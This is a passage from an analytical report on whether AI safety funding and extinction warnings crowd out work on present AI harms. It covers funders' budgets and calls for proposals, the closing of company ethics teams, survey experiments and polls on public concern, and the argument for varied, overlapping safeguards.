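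The label "disengaged" is harsh for many of these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper could receive the label just for not discussing the other field in any depth. A mathematician who leaves hiring out of a proof about reward signals has not refused to discuss it. The scores are also uncertain. Human and model ratings initially agreed only moderately, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings.

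Of the 32 papers that attacked the other side, 26 were ethics papers and six were safety papers. This is consistent with Häggström's observation that ethicists make most of the demands for the other side to step back. But those 26 are 1.5 percent of the ethics papers, so the public quarrel over which harms deserve attention appears in very little of the published research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to work together on problems like the filters that harm speakers of African American English. An engineer may judge a filter by how much abuse it blocks, while a fairness researcher may judge it by whose ordinary speech it blocks by mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other, and who is harmed when they do. Such studies would need people who can measure both, but few of the papers that engaged seriously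 with the other field addressed technical robustness at all.

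## Where the money for work on AI harms goes

Papers take a year or two to appear, so a loss of funding may not yet have affected the work presented at conferences. Grants are also a more direct test of crowding out than papers, because a dollar given to one project cannot go to another. But nobody keeps complete accounts of spending on AI harms, and the largest funders publish totals that measure different things.

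### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives yearly totals for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people. The organization committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors with similar concerns, reports its total in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

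The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with a stake worth $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. Zaremba describes the foundation's program on the dangers of AI in *Resilience in the age of AI*, and Quartz (2026) reports a separate pledge on jobs.

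Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, began in October 2025 with the pledge in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the coalition's first joint grants. Current AI funds AI in the public interest. The French government, several foundations and companies such as Google launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. The European AI & Society Fund, a much smaller funder, describes its year in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026).

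| Funder | Amount | Period | Status | Harms or aims named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | 2024 | Committed | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI |
| | $351 million | 2025 | Committed | |
| | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Forecast of commitments | |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50 million | 2025 | Directed to projects | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience (Zaremba) | Over $130 million | First months of 2026 | Grants close to final | Engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, loss of control, effects on young people |
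| OpenAI Foundation, jobs (Quartz) | $250 million | From May 2026 | Initial pledge | Economic disruption |
| Humanity AI (MacArthur Foundation) | $500 million | Five years from October 2025 | Pledged | Effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security |
| Humanity AI, joint fund (Mellon Foundation) | $8 million | To May 2026 | Awarded | |
| Current AI | $400 million | From February 2025 | Pledged | Lack of open data, open tools and accountability |
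| European AI & Society Fund | €2.4 million | 2025 | Distributed | Effects on health care, migration, consumers and nature |
| British institute | £100 million | From 2023 | Initial government budget | Mainly severe risks from advanced models |
| US institute | $10 million | 2024 | Voted by Congress | Same, with discrimination at first |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Government budget | Risks from advanced AI |
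| US National Science Foundation (NSF), safe learning systems | $20 million | From 2023 | Research grants, partly with Open Philanthropy's money | Unsafe behavior by systems that learn |

AI safety work clearly has more money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed more than a hundred times what the European fund distributed. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026. No row in the table is devoted to discrimination, surveillance or the environment.

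### Why the totals are hard to compare

The table's total would be meaningless because a pledge can take years to become a grant. Seven months after Humanity AI promised $500 million, its joint fund had awarded $8 million and set aside $10 million for an open call. The coalition has spent more than the joint fund has, because members' own grants, such as those in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, also count toward the pledge.

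Coefficient Giving's commitments are firmer but also span multiple years. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A 2026 total that counts such grants in full includes money that the recipients will spend in 2027 or later.

The OpenAI Foundation's figures need the most care because a large part of the money has nothing to do with harm from AI. Early in 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The money unrelated to AI harm includes $100 million for life sciences, announced in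 April, and more than $125 million for scientific datasets, described by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) in *Public Data for Health*.

The OpenAI Foundation, the country's richest charity, gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million of that went to 208 community organizations, which could spend the money as they liked. Some may have worked on harms, but the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which announced another $50 million, mostly describes how AI could help local charities, arts groups and newsrooms. The foundation therefore gave almost nothing in 2025 specifically for work on AI harms.

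Companies' own spending is even harder to count. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a commitment of AI tools, training and technical help. OpenAI decides what those are worth, and giving away model access costs it far less than the list price. The salaries of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably exceed many of the grants in the table, but the companies do not publish them separately.

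Some grants address both kinds of harm. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, yet it gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so a researcher who sorted grants by program title would probably count it as work on present harms. Other grants never become public, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* acknowledges in its count of Coefficient Giving's grants.

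### How a call for proposals decides which harms are eligible

Suppose a university researcher wants $300,000 to test whether popular language models score job applications lower when they come from women. In late 2025 she could have applied to the AI governance program in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026. She would have spent about an hour writing a short expression of interest. Staff would have judged it mainly on her track record, strategic judgment and "theory of change", meaning how the project would make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe.

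Coefficient Giving would have rejected her project at that point because it excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It would consider exceptional proposals outside its six subject areas, which ranged from law to international agreements, but only if they were also relevant to such risks.

She could have changed the project to fit the call, though. Eligible subjects included outside audits of frontier AI companies, so she might have proposed a general auditing method and kept hiring as one example. She would then have had a reason to spend most of her time on more dangerous capabilities. A call for proposals can divert work this way even if no funder cuts its budget for discrimination research, and the grant database would show only a new grant for audits.

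Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for Proposals* for benchmarks, which closed in April 2025, was stricter. Its first "necessary" criterion was that tests measure "capabilities directly relevant to plausible threat models for global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy was most interested in the ability to automate AI research, master unfamiliar hostile environments, undermine human oversight and attack computer systems. The tasks also had to challenge world-class experts, probably for days. Bias has no equivalent of an expert-level task, since a model can mark down a woman's application in a second. Persuasion was eligible as a way for an AI system to escape oversight, but not as a cause of emotional dependence.

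Both calls left some room for work that helps with ordinary harms. The governance call listed an AI incident database as a possible project to fund, and this could record a biased hiring program as easily as a cyberattack. The benchmark call had a second strand on the science of testing, which accepted work on other capabilities if the methods could transfer to dangerous ones.

The same researcher would have fared quite differently under Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (September 2026). It offers $10 million in grants of $75,000 to $1 million for projects on education, on labor and the economy, or on the humanities, arts and culture. Bias in hiring fits under labor, and $300,000 falls in the middle tier. But a project has to be "community-led", with "those most affected by the technological changes" defining its goals, and the call excludes proposals that are "primarily about research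 without advancing community leadership and action".

So she would need a partner, perhaps a union that wanted to use her results to challenge an employer's software. That might produce more change than a paper. But she would still struggle to get money from either funder for a careful measurement that no organization had yet asked for.

The Humanity AI call also omits some harms. It gives workplace surveillance as an example of something workers might challenge, but police use of facial recognition and the electricity and water used by data centers have no obvious place in its three subjects. Residents near a data center would have a better chance of funding in Europe, where the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offers €2 million for work on how people talk about data centers, jobs and young people's lives.

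Private donors are entitled to specialize, and a funding call limited to catastrophe doesn't crowd out work on other harms if other funders support that work. But Coefficient Giving's criteria can also affect how other donors spend their money, because more than 20 other philanthropists had expressed interest in grants it recommends. If those donors rely on its judgment instead of forming their own, its definition of harm guides their giving too.

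### New money and diverted money

Money for AI safety is new if it would not otherwise have paid for any work on AI harms, and diverted if it would have paid for work on a different one. A foundation that grows richer and starts an AI safety program brings in new money, while a foundation that closes its program on surveillance to pay for AI safety work diverts existing money.

Most of the growth at Coefficient Giving seems to come from new money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by over 50 percent in 2025 and that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled, to over $200 million. It planned to give significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. AI safety's share grew, since commitments in that area rose by 109 percent in 2025, but Coefficient Giving never had a large program on algorithmic discrimination or workplace surveillance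 that it could have cut to pay for the increase.

It has also widened its interests a little. In June 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and well-being, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That equals at most 3 percent of what it expected to commit to AI safety that year.

The OpenAI Foundation had very little money before OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Its wealth now consists of OpenAI shares, so it depends on the company's success. That puts the foundation in an awkward position as a funder of research that might show OpenAI's products to be harmful, whether the harm is a pandemic or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot.

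Humanity AI's pledge is harder to classify as new or diverted money. MacArthur describes it as new investment, but a foundation that supports the arts could meet its part by funding AI projects at theaters and museums instead of their other work. That money would be new to AI harms but diverted from the arts. It would not have come from AI safety, and the growth of AI safety did not prevent the coalition from forming. General concern about AI probably helped the coalition, as Häggström's model of a growing pool would suggest.

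The evidence for crowding out differs by harm. Funding for work on labor has increased, since the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million and part of Humanity AI's pledge both came after safety funding took off. The foundation's resilience program now covers children's use of AI as well as pandemics. For discrimination, surveillance and the environment, funders have published no consistent series of figures that starts before the boom, so we can't tell whether total funding fell, but these subjects have at least missed most of the growth. They still receive some money under other headings, since Humanity AI's security theme includes automated decision-making, according to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution*.

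### Cuts to public research

The clearest drop in funding for research on discrimination came from the US government. In April 2025 the NSF, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, began canceling grants that no longer matched its priorities, and gave grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation as examples. Within weeks it had canceled more than a thousand grants across the sciences, though a federal judge later ordered it to restore grants to University of California researchers. The White House also proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut.

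These cancellations had the same political source as the decision to drop bias as a concern from federal AI policy. The NSF did not say it needed the money for AI safety, and a budget cut of that size would have hurt safety researchers too. The cuts make private funders' choices matter more, because a researcher who lost a federal grant for work on biased software could not turn to the largest private funder of research on AI risk.

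An earlier change at the NSF looks more like displacement. In 2019 the agency and Amazon started a joint program on fairness in AI, worth up to $20 million, which made its last call in 2021. Two years later the NSF opened a program on safe learning systems, also worth $20 million. But the fairness program was planned to last three years, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the safety program. The NSF could have renewed the first and still accepted outside money for the second. Its decision not to renew is consistent with a change of fashion, but this is only one case, and the NSF also funds fairness research through its general programs.

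### The closing of company ethics teams

Technology companies closed several ethics teams just as public interest in AI safety rose. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company and cut about half of its staff. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members, as part of 10,000 job cuts. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

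If concern about catastrophe had pushed these teams out, the companies would probably have moved the positions to safety research. Twitter had no such research, and at Meta most of the staff moved to product teams. In a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, a Microsoft executive told the ethics team, months before its closure, that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Pressure to release products explains that closure better than a shift toward safety research does.

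Safety teams were not secure either. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Product development seems to have taken priority over both ethics and safety work.

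Crowding out could still happen inside companies that kept both kinds of staff, where required weapons tests may take up most of the testers' time. Published reorganizations show only the cases where a whole team disappears.

### Safety's share of AI spending

Defenders of safety funding reply that the field was itself neglected for years and is still tiny compared with the industry it tries to restrain. Open Philanthropy's first sizable grant for AI safety, in 2015, was about $1.2 million. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on data centers and other capital projects, mostly for AI. The $1 billion Coefficient Giving expected to commit is about 0.15 percent of that.

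The comparison is rough because data centers are used to serve existing customers as well as to train more capable models, and the safety figure leaves out the companies' own researchers. But even if total spending on safety were ten times higher, it would be only about 1.5 percent of the four companies' capital spending. Those capital budgets hold far more money that could fund research on discrimination than the safety grants do.

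The reply is a weaker defense of how philanthropists divide their money. By the same measure, Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is about 0.015 percent, so the argument from neglect applies even more strongly to present harms. Funders who think a catastrophe would be far worse can still defend the difference on that basis.

A shortage of people may matter more than a shortage of money. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to attract the best candidates. An ethics group funded by a one-year grant would struggle to match those salaries. But Coefficient Giving is recruiting especially from frontier AI companies, including through the call for founders in its *Project Tailwind*. If most recruits come from those companies, the growth of safety work takes staff from AI development,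 but it could shrink fairness research if they come from that field, even if no foundation cuts a grant.

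## Survey experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Public attention affects which harms funders and officials address. Many critics believe that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. Researchers can test part of this claim by showing the warnings to some people and not to others.

### The distraction argument in premises

*Nature* made the argument in a 2023 editorial, as did the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, used such statements to reconstruct it in two premises:

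1. Talk of extinction from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, extinction talk is a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the first premise. They attribute a nearly eightfold rise in generative AI funding in one year to ChatGPT rather than to fear of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

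They also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk does not always come at the expense of another. But they concede some trade-offs. For instance, someone who fears extinction may see little use in removing biased material from training data.

Several of these replies rest on one or two examples. A year after his veto, the same governor signed a law on catastrophic risk and another on chatbots, so the veto was a poor guide to what would follow. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

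AlgorithmWatch makes a different version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to the way longtermists multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives and a policy removes a 1 percent chance of it, the policy saves 10 billion lives on average. That is more than the number of people now alive, so the policy outweighs preventing any harm limited to the present. Yet the 1 percent is only someone's personal judgment, and the calculation leaves out violations of rights. Loi and colleagues conclude that this framework is "designed to override the other".

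Their evidence that such reasoning affects policy is weaker. They point out that a fellowship program run by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not that Heinrich neglected any other harm.

### Three experiments with news headlines

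In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings change what ordinary people worry about. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the survey website Prolific. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

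Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would read different content in the same style. Each of three groups read five items on one topic: existential threats from AI, its immediate dangers, or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

In Studies 1 and 3, participants then rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up two things, so in Studies 2 and 3 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

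The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass that test by chance alone, so they also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
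|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
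| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, although only one of the increases is statistically significant after the adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. In Study 3, more people answered the same question, and the rating rose slightly. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a very small one is still possible.

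In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi infer that immediate harms dominate public concern. The ratings don't fully support this, because someone can consider extinction much less likely than biased hiring and still worry more about extinction.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of AI hype, called Hoes and Gilardi's study a nice paper. He admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the paper studied, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He thought events since 2023 had not borne out either concern.

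### Concern and priorities

The experiments measured individual readers' concern right after they spent a few minutes reading five short texts. Months of front-page warnings could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them.

Ratings are also a weak test of distraction because participants do not have to choose between harms. They can give both extinction and job losses a 9. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies but base their conclusion on the ratings.

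Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure what editors print, what legislators schedule or what funders pay for, and institutions have much less room for competing concerns than a survey does. A foundation's staff might make the calculation that worries AlgorithmWatch, but few newspaper readers would.

The experiments are therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which frightened readers stop caring about ordinary harms. They provide little evidence about institutions, which are the focus of most arguments that crowding out occurs.

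### A test of 18 campaign messages

A later American survey did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want public pressure for regulation to reduce AI risks, including extinction.

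They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. From many such choices, researchers can work out how compelling each message is relative to the others.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

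Trippenbach and colleagues had expected this result. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. Three messages per theme is a small sample, however, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Participants also only chose between sentences, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything.

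If extinction is the least compelling of six themes, it seems unlikely to distract people from the others. This is some evidence against the expectation that the most dramatic problem gets the most attention. But the test did not include discrimination, privacy or the environment, the harms that critics most often call neglected. Inequality, the closest theme to discrimination, also did poorly. The public may care more about jobs and children than about extinction or discrimination.

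Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In this case, a present harm seems to have drawn attention to AI regulation after extinction warnings had not.

### Searches and grants in 2023

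Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's analysis, also cited by Häggström, of the first big wave of extinction warnings. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to people worried about extinction than to their critics. He compared Google searches from January 2022 onward for 14 topics, critics and organizations associated with present harms.

Grunewald used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in each of them, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the 14 effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, seemed to rise with interest in extinction. Interest in copyright and in "AI ethics" seemed to fall, although searches for both grew a great deal over the whole period.

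The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false. A lawsuit by artists or a new chatbot could easily have affected both. Searches are also a crude measure of concern, because someone may look up a critic to argue with her.

Grunewald found no sign of a funding collapse either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations often take months to approve grants, so one awarded that August is little evidence of how warnings that spring affected funding. Grunewald did count the British summit, where three of four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, as weak evidence of crowding out.

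### Public opinion after September 2026

Extinction warnings drew much more attention in September 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together. A *Politico* poll, reported by Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, then found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About a quarter thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt.

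Some commentators revived the distraction argument by accusing companies of promoting fear of extinction to draw attention away from harms such as plagiarism and water use. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) replies that many researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is a strong answer to the charge of bad faith, but it does not settle whether the warnings distract from present harms, since sincere warnings can take up just as much news coverage.

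Fear of extinction had grown since the first wave, at least on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, comes closest to a before-and-after measure of views on everyday harm. It found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. It also found that 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

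Concern about daily life therefore did not fall as warnings of extinction spread. This is evidence that the warnings did not distract people from present harms, but it is not conclusive, because concern might have risen if there had been no warnings. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll had reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their lives. That growth seems to have paused.

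Worry about jobs was already rising before September. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared technology would make their own jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. Gallup published that figure on September 15, so most of the interviews probably came before the surge.

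Jobs remained a concern in a late September poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and as many wanted it to keep AI under human control, so most people evidently wanted both.

Stated concern is also a poor guide to political priorities. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Fear of extinction was taking up very little of voters' political attention at that point, so it could hardly have displaced much else, though the September surge may have changed that.

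None of these polls shows how concern about discrimination, surveillance or sexual deepfakes changed between the months before September and the weeks after it. In March, YouGov asked about several harms separately and found that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, 76 percent about government surveillance and 41 percent about human extinction. But the questions were about technology in general, so the answers cannot serve as a baseline for fears about AI. Polls also cannot show whether editors dropped stories about present harms to make room for extinction. That would require counting news stories by type of harm.

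## The case for varied, overlapping safeguards

Every AI safety framework leaves out some harms, whether or not it crowds out other ways of recognizing them. Drafters can respond by listing more harms, as UNESCO did, but they can list only the harms they already know about. Another response is to keep several safeguard regimes in force at once, each with its own definition of harm, kind of evidence and enforcers, so that one can catch what another misses.

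One safeguard has sometimes made up for gaps in another by accident. An EU requirement brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents, and regulators used older laws against Grok's sexualized images when the AI Act was of little help. Supporters of varied safeguards want to keep such overlap on purpose, even where it looks wasteful.

### Older ideas behind the proposal

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who wanted to assign each task to a single agency. Landau (1969) opens *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with a plane whose rudder malfunctioned in flight. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane, which Landau calls "a very redundant system". Agencies also make mistakes that someone has to notice. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus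 may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau warns that in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected". If two agencies examine the same problem separately and disagree, at least one is probably wrong.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a reason to vary safeguards, not just duplicate them. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. If 24 disturbances each call for a different response, a regulator with only eight responses cannot always reach the desired outcome. An agency whose only power is to delay the release of new models can do nothing about a biased welfare program already in use. But Ashby's law doesn't require separate agencies, since one agency with many powers would also satisfy it.

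Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage water and fisheries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies this work to AI. In Ostrom's cases, public bodies, private users and civic groups all took part in decisions, an arrangement known as polycentric governance. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, summarize the later argument that under this arrangement rules can start to work at several scales at once, and people can compare the results of different policies. Ostrom's evidence applies only partly to AI, because people who fish can usually see when the fish run out, and they suffer for it, while a company that trains a hiring model may never meet the applicants it disadvantages.

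### How a shared blind spot changes the odds

If three regimes each miss a given harm with probability 0.2, and they fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Out of 1,000 harms, one regime alone would miss about 200, while about eight would escape all three.

If 30 percent of each regime's failures come from one shared cause, such as a list of harms that all three copied from the same place, the chance that this cause makes all three fail together is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Each regime also has a 0.14 chance of failing for its own reasons, and the chance that all three do so at once is 0.14³, or about 0.003. The total chance that all three fail is therefore about 0.063, nearly eight times as high as before.

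| Arrangement | Harms that every regime misses, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One regime | 200 |
| Two regimes, no shared cause | 40 |
| Three regimes, no shared cause | 8 |
| Three regimes, 30% of failures shared | 63 |
| Four regimes, 30% of failures shared | 60 |
| Three regimes, 15% of failures shared | 35 |

Variety among regimes matters more than their number. Adding a fourth regime with the same blind spot barely helps, and even a hundred of them would still miss 60 harms. Halving that blind spot helps much more. Two regimes with no common cause of failure miss fewer harms than any number of regimes that share 30 percent of their failures.

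AI frameworks plausibly share causes of failure. OpenAI adopted one of Meta's criteria for choosing risks, the drafters of the EU code deliberately followed company frameworks, and the British and American institutes now focus on much the same subjects as the companies. If all these bodies run biological and cyber tests, the public has several chances to catch a weapons risk but perhaps none to catch emotional dependence.

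The numbers in the table are invented, and real regimes do not miss harms at random, because some harms are harder for everyone to notice. Suppose half of all harms are easy to notice and half are hard, and each regime misses 2 percent of the easy ones and 38 percent of the hard ones. Each regime still misses 20 percent overall, but about 27 harms in 1,000 would get past all three instead of eight, even if nobody had copied anyone else's list.

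### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence directly. In "N-version programming", several people separately write programs for the same job, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. They accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

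They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected number of such cases would have been about 127. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

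About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. When asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

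Redundancy still helped a great deal, though far less than the theory predicted. The published counts imply that a program chosen at random failed about 700 of the million tests, while two chosen at random both failed the same test only about 13 times. If failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no practical experiment can establish that separately written programs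 fail independently. The same problem applies to safeguards against an engineered pandemic, because nobody can observe enough pandemics to find out whether the safeguards fail together.

The experiment is only an analogy for regulation. It shows that different people given the same task can make the same mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that three agencies with the same definition of harm would make independent mistakes. It doesn't show that different definitions would solve the problem, because all the students had the same specification.

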